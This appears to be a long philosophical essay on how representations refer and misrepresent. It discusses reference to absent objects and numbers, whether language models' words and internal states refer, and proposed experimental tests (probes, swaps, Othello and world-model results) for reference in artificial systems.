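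Boyd's mechanisms can include a whole community and its scientific methods, whereas Buckner starts with the learning of a single animal. For Boyd, unlike Kripke, the original naming of water does not settle what the word refers to. *Boyd's pragmatist theory of reference, maybe* recounts that Dickinson Miller drew a similar contrast in 1899, writing that earlier empiricists had asked where a conception came from, while James asked where it was going.

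The account deals well with "phlogiston". Chemists' claims about phlogiston did not become increasingly true of any substance as research continued, and chemists eventually stopped using the term. The account therefore implies that the term referred to nothing.

The case of a community with no tendency to investigate is less clear. If its members would have gone on drinking and washing forever without asking what water was made of, nothing would have led them to restrict the word to H2O rather than apply it to any liquid that quenches thirst. Putnam would say they still referred to H2O, because that was the liquid they were drinking.

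### Measuring error from the inside

Some philosophers who regard the brain as a system for minimizing prediction error have proposed a measure of misrepresentation that the brain could use without stepping outside itself. Such a brain has a model of how causes in the world produce its sensory input. Given some input e, the model implies a probability p(h | e) for each hypothesis h about the cause. Calculating this exactly is often too difficult, so the brain uses an approximation, q(h). The distance between the two is

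D = Σ q(h) ln [q(h) / p(h | e)]

The sum covers all the hypotheses. D, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the approximation matches what the model implies and positive otherwise.

Suppose a hunter sees a shape on a pond. Her model implies a probability of 0.9 that it is a duck and 0.1 that it is a decoy, but after a hasty look she settles on 0.6 and 0.4. Then D is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If she thinks again and settles on 0.9 and 0.1, D falls to zero.

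However, her model may be wrong about the pond. If nine out of ten such shapes on the pond are decoys, the right probability for a duck is 0.1. The divergence between her model and the pond is then about 1.76, even though her internal measure is zero. Defenders of the measure recognize this and measure objective misrepresentation with a second divergence, between the model and the actual causes. They argue that the two divergences will tend to fall together because sensory input corrects the model. This is plausible for a hunter who walks up to the shapes, but such correction would not help Oscar.

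On this view, a model represents the world by resembling its causal structure, and each part gets its content from its place in the whole. A child with a single category for cats and tigers therefore has the structure slightly wrong. If her model assigns the category one typical size with some variation around it, it will predict too many medium-sized animals. Buckner would say that her category is already about cats and that she applies it too widely.

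Neither divergence determines which pond the hunter is thinking about. To calculate the second divergence, we have to choose a pond to compare with her model, and any other pond with the same proportion of decoys would give the same result. Similarly, a map can be accurate while the person using it is wrong about which street she is on. Defenders of the structural view acknowledge this as a separate kind of error but expect it to be rare in a system with a good model.

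Other philosophers accept that models represent by resemblance but attribute content to the signals passing between levels of the brain on the basis of the signals' function. For instance, learning preserves a rat's signals about a lever because responding to them helps the rat press it and get food. Suppose someone wakes at night and mistakes a pile of clothes on a chair for an intruder. On this account, the predictions in her brain correspond to the chair but misdescribe it as an intruder.

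But the error signal she receives when she turns on the light carries only the information that a prediction was wrong by a certain amount, which does not single out the chair. The signal concerns the chair only because the prediction did, and the prediction concerned that chair rather than an identical one next door because light from that chair was reaching her eyes.

### One thing rather than a kind

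Buckner's definition also has a gap here, because F+ is a property, such as being a duck, while a chair is a particular thing. Correction that works by finding features that occur together could teach a robot what push-doors are like, but not how to tell the left door from an exact duplicate.

Buckner does discuss one case about a particular person. Oedipus has separate representations of his wife Jocasta and of his mother, and merges them when he learns that they are the same woman. The merger shows that both representations had been about one person, but it was correct because both led back to her. If a messenger had lied to him that Jocasta and some other woman were the same person, Oedipus might have merged his representations of them just as firmly, and they would still have been about two people.

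Imogen Dickie offers a forward-looking account of thoughts about particular objects, which Buckner describes in a note. On her view, a body of beliefs is about an object if and only if the thinker's way of justifying them converges on that object, so that the thinker would be unlucky if the beliefs did not match it and not merely lucky if they did. Buckner classes the account as non-naturalist because it relies on notions such as luck and justification. Someone who keeps her eyes on Husserl's ball as she walks round it meets Dickie's condition, because she is tracking the ball and can find out that she was wrong about the back.

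The hospital robot that mistook another trolley for trolley-7 shows why the direction of correction is not enough to determine which particular thing a representation is about. Once the robot had accepted the wrong reading, every later reading made its position estimate more accurate for the other trolley. If the record had already been about whichever trolley correction was likely to lead to, switching to the other trolley would not have been a mistake.

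Suppose a porter later scans the label on trolley-7 and the robot corrects its record. The correction shows which trolley the record was originally about only because the robot had been tracking trolley-7 before the switch. Without that earlier contact, neither moving the estimate back to trolley-7 nor leaving it where it was would count as a correction.

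## Reference to things one cannot interact with, and the words of language models

The hospital robot could correct its record because trolley-7 was still somewhere in the building. But people also refer to things they cannot interact with. Napoleon died in 1821, the number 91 has no location, and a signal sent today would never reach the most distant galaxies that telescopes show, because the universe is expanding too fast. People make mistakes about such things too. Many believe that Napoleon was unusually short, though he was about 1.68 metres tall, and someone may believe that 91 is prime, though it is 7 × 13. If a sense consists of anticipated interactions, it is hard to see what these beliefs consist of or what makes them about Napoleon and 91.

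Bickhard can answer part of this objection. *Naming Does Not Necessitate Existence* (Downes, 2007) includes his reply alongside Downes's criticisms. In it, Bickhard points out that representation consists of indications that an interaction is possible, not of the possibilities themselves. Someone who thinks Napoleon is alive could therefore be mistakenly ready to shake his hand. But a historian knows that Napoleon is dead and isn't ready to meet him, yet she can think about him better than most people.

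### Traces and records

The historian's anticipations may instead concern things that Napoleon left behind. If she believes he was very short, she will expect one of his uniforms to fit a small man, and measuring it can prove her wrong. James gave a similar answer about Caesar, appealing to the manuscript that Caesar wrote. The same answer works for many distant galaxies, because light that left them long ago is still arriving and an astronomer can anticipate what a longer exposure will show.

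The historian's thought is about Napoleon rather than the uniform, for the same reason that answered the problem of depth for the robot's readings. The uniform, the letters and the memoirs of people who met Napoleon have a common source, and she uses each of them to revise a single set of beliefs about him. If the uniform turns out to be a forgery, she stops using it as evidence, but she doesn't change her mind about whom she was thinking of.

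Some facts have left no trace. Perhaps Napoleon dreamed of his son on the night before Waterloo and told nobody. A historian can wonder whether he did, and her thought is about Napoleon because other traces connect her to him. But she can't anticipate any interaction that would test this claim, so she must understand it by combining what she has learned elsewhere about dreams, sons and Napoleon.

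A galaxy may also be so far away that its light will never reach us. Astronomers can describe such galaxies in general, but they can't single one out. That seems the right result, since nobody has ever thought about a particular one.

### Borrowing from people who had contact

Most people have never examined Napoleon's letters and learned his name from others. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists Peano, Napoleon, electrons and black holes as things that a speaker can refer to without having perceived them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of enriched uranium, which people can think about even though few have ever been near it. This is derived reference, which a user of a word gets from other people's contact with the object. Someone with a false belief about Napoleon's height can still refer to him, because the link to him runs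 through other people.

Not everyone can borrow reference from someone else, however. Bickhard makes a similar argument about codes in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, where he argues that codes must ultimately get their content from something that isn't a code. His argument is about content, and a name can pass from one person to another with very little content, as it did to the man who knew only that Feynman was a physicist or something. But the same reasoning applies to reference. Somebody must have referred to Napoleon without borrowing, and we still need a theory of how that person did it.

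### Building on simpler representations

A defender of the anticipation theory could restrict it to simple cases, such as the frog's flick and the child's block, and explain other representations as built from these. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw a similar line between basic and complex representations. For example, some cells in the brain's first visual area respond to edges, and their content does not depend on any other representation. Cells that respond to shapes get part of their content from the edge cells.

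This reply could in principle cover everything, but most of the explanation is still missing. Someone can combine "galaxy", "light" and "never" into a description of galaxies that nobody will see. But when a combined description is meant to pick out one particular thing, it does so by fitting that thing, so mistaken descriptions raise the same problem as before.

Numbers are the hardest case. In *Knowing Levels and Developmental Stages* (1986), Bickhard and the psychologist Robert Campbell proposed an approach to abstract knowledge in which one system interacts with the world and a second system interacts with the first. The second can represent properties that the first has but can't represent. Suppose the delivery robot stops pushing a door after three failed tries. The pushing system doesn't represent the number three. A second system that could run such routines and compare them might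 distinguish those that stop after three tries from those that stop after four, and anticipate when a new one will stop. It could then have expectations about the number three without ever interacting with it.

The approach also suggests how someone can be wrong about 91. Suppose someone thinks it is prime, and so expects that she can't arrange 91 pebbles in several equal rows of more than one pebble. Then she tries seven rows and finds 13 in each. Her belief was about 91 because she can count to it, which doesn't depend on whether it is prime. Each number has a unique position in the count, so a description can pick out 91, whereas the description of the hotel doors failed because doors in another hotel could fit it too.

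Nobody has run a routine that counts to a number with a trillion digits, so the account must rely on the rule for adding one rather than on counting. Putnam's permutation argument is also stronger for numbers. A causal theorist could reply that "cat" is causally linked to cats and not to cherries, but numbers don't cause anything. If we swap 91 with 92 and reinterpret "prime", "plus one" and the rest of arithmetic to match, every true statement of arithmetic stays true. In *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), Paul Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not objects, and that arithmetic is about the structure shared by all sequences that could serve as the numbers. If he was right, the swap makes no difference to anything arithmetic is about.

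| Case | Anticipating traces | Borrowing | Building on simpler representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon | Yes, through his letters and uniforms | Yes, from people who met him | Only through a description, which may be false of him |
| A galaxy whose old light still arrives | Yes, through further observations | Yes, from astronomers who observed it | Only through a description, which may be false of it |
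| A galaxy whose light will never arrive | No | No, because nobody has observed it | As one of a kind, but not as a particular galaxy |
| The number 91 | No, because it has no effects | No, because nobody had causal contact with it | Yes, if counting to it is enough |

### Whether a model's words refer

A large language model learns from an enormous quantity of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Suppose one produces the sentence "Napoleon was very short". We can ask whether the word "Napoleon" has derived reference to the emperor and whether any state inside the model refers to him, and the answers may differ. The word "Napoleon" in a printed encyclopedia, for example, refers to the emperor, but the book has no internal state that keeps track of him.

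Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a model's words may refer even though the model has never interacted with anything those words are about. The people who wrote the text it learned from used words to refer to things, and this history may be enough to connect the model's words to the same things.

Mandelkern and Linzen support this with an example about Peano. In the version retold in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a speaker called Lucy has never had any contact with Peano, and her only belief about him is false. She still refers to him when she uses his name, because she got it from people who used it for him. They conclude that a model need not know what a thing is like to refer to it either.

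*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that this doesn't follow from the causal theory alone. Kripke also required the speaker to intend to use a name with the same reference as the person she learned it from. Lucy can have this intention without knowing anything about Peano or about how names get their referents. So her case shows that reference doesn't require knowledge, but leaves open whether it requires intention.

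The intention matters because people use many names for more than one thing. "Napoleon" is also the name of a pig in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, and a model's training text contains both uses. Lucy's intention to talk about the man her friends were discussing determines which use she continues. In a model's case, the text so far would have to determine this. If a reader asks about Orwell's farm and the model answers that Napoleon drove out Snowball, the question has led the model to continue the use that concerns the pig.

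Even someone who doubts that this is an intention can think that it plays the same role. The man who named his aardvark "Napoleon" broke with the earlier use by applying the name to something new, which a model does not do when it keeps using a name as its sources did. So Mandelkern and Linzen seem to have the better case for established names, unless there is an independent reason to think that only someone with intentions can continue a practice of using a name.

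Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept a version of this conclusion in *On the Referential Capacity of Language Models* (2024), which they call an internalist rejoinder. Internalists explain meaning mainly by what goes on in a speaker's mind. Baggio and Murphy agree that the argument works for a narrow class of expressions such as "Peano", but they warn against extending it to reference in general. The phrase "the door on your left" illustrates the problem. A history of use determines what "door" applies to, but no chain of earlier uses connects the whole phrase to a particular door. If a model writes it to a hotel guest, the phrase refers to a door, if at all, because of where the guest is standing.

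### Names that a model coins

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald find a harder case in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They discuss bibliotechnism, the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a printing press or a photocopier, and that its words get their meaning from the human writing it was trained on. They defend this view against the objection that models produce new sentences, since a new sentence can inherit its meaning from old words. But a model can also use a new name for a new thing, and that name has no earlier use from which to inherit a referent.

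Suppose an engineer gives a language model the error log of a hotel's computer system. The model finds a pattern nobody had noticed and writes that a single fault, which it names "Marlowe", causes all the errors. It adds that Marlowe is a bug in the booking program. The engineer adopts the name and later discovers that the cause is a failing disk.

The engineer might give the name its referent when she adopts it. But then "Marlowe" in the model's first message referred to nothing, although she seems to have learned something from that message about a fault in her system. Or the name might be short for a description made of words already in use, as "Neptune" could have been for Le Verrier. If the description is "the mistake in the booking program that causes these errors", it fits nothing, so the name refers to nothing and the model has not misdescribed the fault. If it is "the cause of these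 errors", it fits the disk. Le Verrier could decide which description fixed his name and which merely said something about its bearer, but we can't tell this from the model's words.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem would be simple to solve if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has these if and only if the assumption that it has them explains its behaviour well. They add that this doesn't require the system to be conscious or intelligent. An interpretationist can say that the model intended to name whatever was causing the errors.

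Evans's account offers another way to explain what "Marlowe" refers to. The failing disk caused the log entries that gave the model the information it associates with the name. The disk is therefore the dominant source of that information, and the claim about the booking program misdescribes the disk. This explanation identifies the right fault without first settling whether the model has intentions. But it assumes that something in the model holds the information together as information about one thing, as a person's body of information does. So when a model coins a name, it is difficult to answer the question about its words without also answering the question about its internal states.

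### What would connect an internal state to the world

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a version of this second question in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would be led from words to other words and never find out what any of them stands for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Modern language models calculate with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they face the same problem. A vector's position among other vectors doesn't by itself connect it to anything outside the model.

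People use "grounding" for several different relations, so Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of dogs to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds or movements that the same system represents |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker takes "dog" to mean in the conversation |
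| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

Only the referential kind reaches the dogs. Linking a word to an image, for example, raises the question of what connects the image to a dog. (They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them.)

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. The system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying this information. The second condition comes from the tradition of Millikan and Dretske, and it makes error possible.

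Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can easily meet the first condition. People write about the world, so text carries information about it, and a model trained on text is one more link in a chain of testimony. In a later post about the paper, they acknowledge that such a model depends completely on these chains, while people depend on them for only part of what they know.

Their main argument about the second condition concerns training after a model has learned to predict text. Developers often show people two of the model's answers and ask which is better. If people prefer the more accurate answer, training strengthens the internal states that help produce accurate answers. An answer's accuracy depends on the world and not just on other text, so these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. The model can still make mistakes, just as a heart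 has the function of pumping blood but sometimes fails to do so.

More tentatively, they argue that learning to predict text may be enough in some areas. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorizing descriptions. Their best example is a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and developed internal states that track the board. They don't expect this to happen everywhere, because most text doesn't follow such strict rules.

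In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if this later training, a marginal step, made the difference between referring and not referring. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states refer is a separate matter from how impressive the system is. Many simple animals have states that refer, and a system could produce impressive text without having any such states.

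A more serious difficulty is that people reward the answers they believe, whether or not they are true. Suppose they compare 100 pairs of answers, one true and one false in each, and choose the true one 90 times. A state that tracks what these people believe would have led to reward 100 times, while one that tracks the facts would have done so only 90 times. This is Dretske's problem with the specks and the flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard general worries about the determinacy of content as misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. But here the two candidates predict different answers in the ten cases where people chose the false one, so the choice between them is partly empirical. On either interpretation, the state would carry information about something outside the text, since people's beliefs are part of the world too.

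Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks the dependence on human judges defeats the argument. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, but a model that gives a false answer loses only the approval of a judge who notices. On his view, the model is connected to the world only through the judges. A child, by contrast, has met cats before she learns the word "cat", and the word becomes linked to what she retained from those encounters.

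This is a good reason to deny that a model's states are basic representations. It is less clearly a reason to deny that they refer, because someone who knows uranium only from books has also borrowed her connection to it. Cojocariu could answer that this person has handled other metals and met other people, so her borrowed connection builds on her own interactions. The disagreement is then about whether a system can borrow all of its reference or only some.

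Because the second condition concerns history, two identical models can differ in what they refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting values happen to be identical to a trained model's values. It would produce the same text, but they hold that its states would refer to nothing, because nothing selected them. Its word "Napoleon" would have no derived reference either, since no chain of use leads to that word, although a reader would take it to be about the emperor.

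In an ordinary model, a word can also refer to something other than what the internal state behind it tracks. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may divide the world differently from people because its training was so different from human learning. A state that helps it produce the word "cat" might track a category that only partly overlaps with cats. The word could still refer to cats, as it does when people use it.

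### What tools change

Many systems now let a model run programs, search for documents or control a machine, and then give it the results. Suppose a model writes that a file has 200 lines, runs a command that counts them, and receives the number 143. That number came from the file itself, without anyone first describing the file. If the model then writes "it has 143 lines", it has corrected its description of the file. Running a command and expecting a result also has the form of a test, an action followed by an observation, so it is closer to anticipated interaction than predicting the next word of a finished text is.

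The connection to one computer determines which file this is, just as a cable connected each copy of the chess program to its own board. The file's name isn't enough, since another computer may have a file with the same name. If someone switched the connection to another computer between two commands, the model could combine results from two files and treat them as facts about one.

Tools make less difference to words that already had derived reference. "Napoleon" referred to Napoleon before the model could search for anything, but searching lets the model check what it says about him. A model that has written that Napoleon was very short can look up records of his height and revise the claim, much as the historian can, though what it finds is usually more human writing.

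A tool does not automatically give the model's internal states a new function. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out. The developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so on this account the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. RT-2 and OpenVLA differ because their developers trained them to turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. That training can select states because they carry information about the things the robot has to handle. The same would apply to a model trained on whether its commands worked.

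A causal theorist might say that the count of 143 lines is enough to connect the model to the file, with or without such training. The two views can be combined. Training could give a state the general function of recording whatever file the latest result came from, and the causal connection during the task could determine which file that is. The state could then refer to a file created after training ended.

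The model may not do the referring alone, however. Suppose the system saves a note saying that the file has 143 lines, and a fresh copy of the model reads the note the next day. The first copy's temporary states are gone, but the note and the connection to the same computer link the new copy to yesterday's file. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the bearer of content in such a system is the model, the planning component, the whole arrangement at one moment, or a loop of actions over time. If someone has replaced the file overnight, the note is wrong about the new file only if something in that arrangement has kept the note attached to the file's location on the computer, rather than to the file whose lines the first copy counted.

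## How to test whether an artificial system's internal state refers

An experimenter could find out what that note is about by moving yesterday's file to another folder, putting a new file in its old place, and asking the system to check the note. If the system looks for the moved file, it treats the note as being about that file. If it counts the lines of the new file, it treats the note as being about whatever is in that place. Unlike the note, which is in English, a state inside a neural network is a list of numbers that nobody chose, but similar experiments can show what it is linked to and what happens when part of it is false.

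### Why decoding a feature is not enough

Researchers often begin with a probe, a small program trained to read a feature of the input from a network's internal activity. If the probe works on new examples, the activity carries information about that feature.

But a state can carry information without representing anything, as in Bickhard's neutrino detector. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, borrows Peter Wallis's example of the Weather Rock, which hangs from a tree at an Australian club. According to the sign beside it, it is raining when the rock is wet and windy when the rock swings. The rock reliably indicates the weather but makes no use of that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds that a system's later operations may not depend on what its states are about, however much information those states carry.

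*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that activity in a language model represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property.

A probe is enough to test the first criterion. The information that activity h carries about a property Z is

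I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know h. If a trolley is on the left as often as on the right, there is one bit of uncertainty about its side. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new examples then shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits of information about the trolley's side.

To test for use, researchers have to change the activity so that probes become less certain about one property but give roughly the same readings for others. They then check whether the system does worse in the expected way. In one of Harding's examples, a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1%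 "were", it may also do worse at the task, but its predictions still reflect a singular subject. Researchers don't know in advance how the rest of the network uses the activity, so they should try several probes. Otherwise they might erase the information in a form that the network doesn't use.

For the third criterion, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. It may have taken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing the model's activity so that probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving everything else unchanged, should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this criterion on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. Omitting it may be reasonable when deciding whether a state represents at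 all, but a theory of reference has to specify what a mistaken state is about.

These criteria still don't show that a state refers to anything outside the system. Harding deliberately sets that question aside by defining representation relative to a chosen task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria to a small network that compares inputs. One part of the network carries information about whether two faces show the same expression, and it can misrepresent this. But this description assumes that the inputs represent faces, and the same circuit would be comparing shirts if its inputs came from shirts.

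### Five tests on one robot

Suppose a hospital trains a robot by trial and error to deliver trolleys. A nurse assigns it a trolley and tells it the destination. Porters may move the trolley, so the robot has to keep track of it and deliver it when she calls. Nobody programmed the robot to keep a record of the trolley, but engineers find a pattern of activity, T, from which a probe can read the assigned trolley's position. They want to know whether T refers to that trolley.

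| Test | Evidence for reference | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Changing the state changes what the system does towards the object | Behaviour stays the same, or gets worse in every respect |
| Anticipation | The state supports different predictions for different actions | The state only triggers a fixed response |
| Misdescription | When one feature is false, the system acts on the same object and corrects the same record | The system turns to something that fits better, or starts a new record |
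| Substitution | The state stays with the object when objects or their appearances change places | The state stays with the appearance or the place |
| Correction | Further learning keeps the state closer to the object | Further learning keeps it closer to something else that predicted reward |

To test whether the robot uses T, the engineers change T so that the probe reads a position 2 metres to the left of the trolley's real one, without changing the readings for beds and doors. If the robot reaches 2 metres to the left of the trolley, it was using T to find the trolley. If its reach doesn't change, T may be like the Weather Rock, or the network could have a second copy of the position elsewhere. The engineers should then tilt the camera, which moves the trolley's image but not the trolley. If T is about the trolley and the robot can register the tilt, the position in T should stay the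 same. If the position shifts with the image, T is more likely to be about the image.

A reflex could pass the first test, because T might only steer the wheels. So the engineers compare the network's predictions when the robot is about to pull the trolley and when it is about to drive round it. The network should predict that pulling with a certain force will bring the trolley closer, and that driving round it will bring the far side into view. Changing the position in T should change both predictions to match. The engineers can also lock the trolley's brakes. If the network predicted that a pull would succeed and responds differently when it fails, the robot has registered a prediction error.

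For the misdescription test, they change whatever part of T carries the trolley's weight, so that the robot takes a full trolley for an empty one. They also park an empty trolley nearby. If T is about whatever fits it best, the robot should go to the empty trolley. If T is about the assigned one, the robot should go to that, pull too gently, and raise its estimate of the weight. The destination shows whether the robot has corrected the old record or started a new one. Nothing about the trolley's appearance indicates that it belongs on the fourth floor, so if the robot still takes it there, the record has survived the correction. (Uber's system in the Tempe crash would have failed here, since it dropped the woman's earlier positions when it reclassified her.)

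Next, the engineers put the assigned trolley on the left under a blue cover and another trolley on the right under a green one. While the robot watches, a porter either swaps the trolleys with their covers on or swaps only the covers. The table shows where the robot should go.

| What T follows | After the trolleys change places | After only the covers change places |
|---|---|---|
| The assigned trolley | Right | Left |
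| The blue cover | Right | Right |
| The place on the left | Left | Left |

The engineers need both swaps, because each one alone leaves two of these possibilities indistinguishable. They learn less from a swap that the robot can't see. If the porter exchanges two identical trolleys while the robot is switched off, the robot will go to the wrong one even if T refers to the assigned trolley. A person who missed the swap would make the same mistake. This mistake shows that the robot has lost track of the trolley, but it doesn't show what the record was about before the swap.

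The test of correction concerns what the robot learned to follow. Suppose the assigned trolley always carried an electronic tag during training, and a scanner at the delivery point rewarded the robot when the scanner detected the tag. The robot could then earn the reward equally well by following the trolley or the tag. If the engineers move the tag to a laundry basket and the robot delivers the basket, T may have been about the tag all along, or the robot may have mistaken the basket for its trolley.

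Further training can help to separate these explanations, but it could also give T a new function rather than reveal the old one. If the scanner still provides the reward, the robot will get better at finding tags whatever T was about before. If a nurse rewards the robot for bringing the trolley, it will probably learn to ignore the tag. It is therefore better to watch the robot before giving it any reward. A basket has no wheels, so pulling it should produce prediction errors. If these errors alone send the robot back to the trolley, that is evidence that T was about the trolley. The engineers can also compare how quickly the robot learns each task. If T was already about the trolley, the robot should need few examples to learn to separate the trolley from the tag.

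A robot that passed all five tests would have a state linked to one trolley, and the state would stay linked to it even if the robot had false beliefs about it. This is about as much evidence of reference as we have for most animals. Passing the tests would not answer Putnam, who could reinterpret the engineers' descriptions of the results along with everything else.

### From Othello to the planets

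In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game played with discs, from records of games. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. Probes could read the positions of the discs from the network's activity. When the researchers changed this activity to correspond to a different arrangement of discs, the network's predicted moves changed to match. The network therefore met the criteria of information and use.

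Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later complicated this result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, pointing out that probes of an Othello network give different results depending on whether researchers describe the discs by colour or by whose turn it is. They therefore study how a network learns rather than its internal activity. They give it a small amount of data from a new task and see how it generalizes, because a network that has learned about boards should generalize based on the board.

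In their Othello experiment, Vafa and colleagues assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random and trained networks to give the right number for a record of moves. Two records that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and records that lead to different boards should often get different ones. They scored both properties, with 1 as a perfect score. A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, scored 0.70 and 0.62 if it had first learned to predict moves, and 0.71 and 0.84 if it had not. Learning to predict moves improved the other four types of network on the first property, but it made all five worse at telling boards apart.

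The networks seem to have merged boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to write out the whole board, the result often contained errors but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. In the first experiment, the networks also gave more similar answers for two different boards if those boards had the same legal moves. In the language of predictive state representations, the networks had learned the results of one-step tests. Two boards can have the same results on those tests but different results on longer ones, because a disc that doesn't affect the legal moves now may affect them three moves later.

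The networks' states could still be about the board. A list of legal moves describes a board incompletely, but even an incomplete or mistaken description can refer to something. We couldn't say which board the states were about, though, because two games with the same moves give the network the same input, even if they took place in different cities.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. They then trained it on some of the true forces on the planets in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples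 of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In three of them, the force didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that had the true masses, velocities and relative positions produced the correct law each time.

This may be partly because of how the network received the positions. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) note that each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and that the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the network's representations of the bins only with an R² of about 0.86. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training examples, transformers learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited a transformer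 to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force.

So the same training task can produce quite different models of the planets, but that is a difference in sense. Kepler described the orbit of Mars with an ellipse without knowing Newton's law, and we still take him to have been referring to Mars. Finding Newton's law in the network wouldn't show that the network referred to a planet, either, since two solar systems can obey the same law.

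### What a capable agent must contain

The networks in these experiments only made predictions, whereas a robot also has to act. Researchers often say that such a system needs a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that this term can mean a model that predicts the results of actions, a video generator or a learned simulator, and that one can even regard a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as containing a world model.

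In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of that last claim. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, including sequences such as "reach the lift, then open the door". A goal's depth is the number of steps in its sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, where δ is its maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between them never change. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions, always observes the full state, and doesn't choose at random.

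The proof works by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose we want to find out how likely a robot thinks a door is to open. We give it a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and push the door 100 times with at most k successes, or turn right and push it 100 times with more than k successes. If the door opens with probability 0.9, a competent robot will turn right when k is 80 and left when k is 95. We can estimate the probability its choices imply from the value of k at which it switches, without looking inside it.

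If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.9 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.14 at depth 11 and 0.045 at depth 101. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals.

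They also show that the method recovers nothing from an agent that pursues only immediate results, because such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing the probabilities. The Othello networks were not agents in this sense, but their training also did little to make them learn more about the board than the next move required.

The theorem proves that the agent's choices contain a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. In Harding's terms, it establishes information but not use. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows.

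*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random or can't see the full state, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so the agent only has to make the right first choice, which depends on the probabilities, and can then wander at random until it achieves the goal. The agent could therefore achieve a goal without realizing it.

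This is possible because the goals concern the real states of the environment, not the agent's observations. Cifuentes notes that if they concerned observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. The theorem thus assumes that a goal such as "reach the lift" is about the lift. It can't explain how the agent's states come to be about that lift, and the probabilities we recover would fit an identical building equally well.

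High scores in unfamiliar environments have the same limitation. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments that a player has to learn by trying things out. A system probably needs useful anticipations about the effects of its actions to do well on it. But we can't tell from a high score whether an internal state is about an object in the environment or about a pattern that predicts the next observation. A researcher would have to swap objects or falsify their features to find out.

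### Keeping features with the right object

The misdescription test depends on what psychologists call binding, or keeping the features of each object together. A robot that mixes up the colours of a trolley and a bed might seem to have a false belief about the trolley when it has no separate record of either object.

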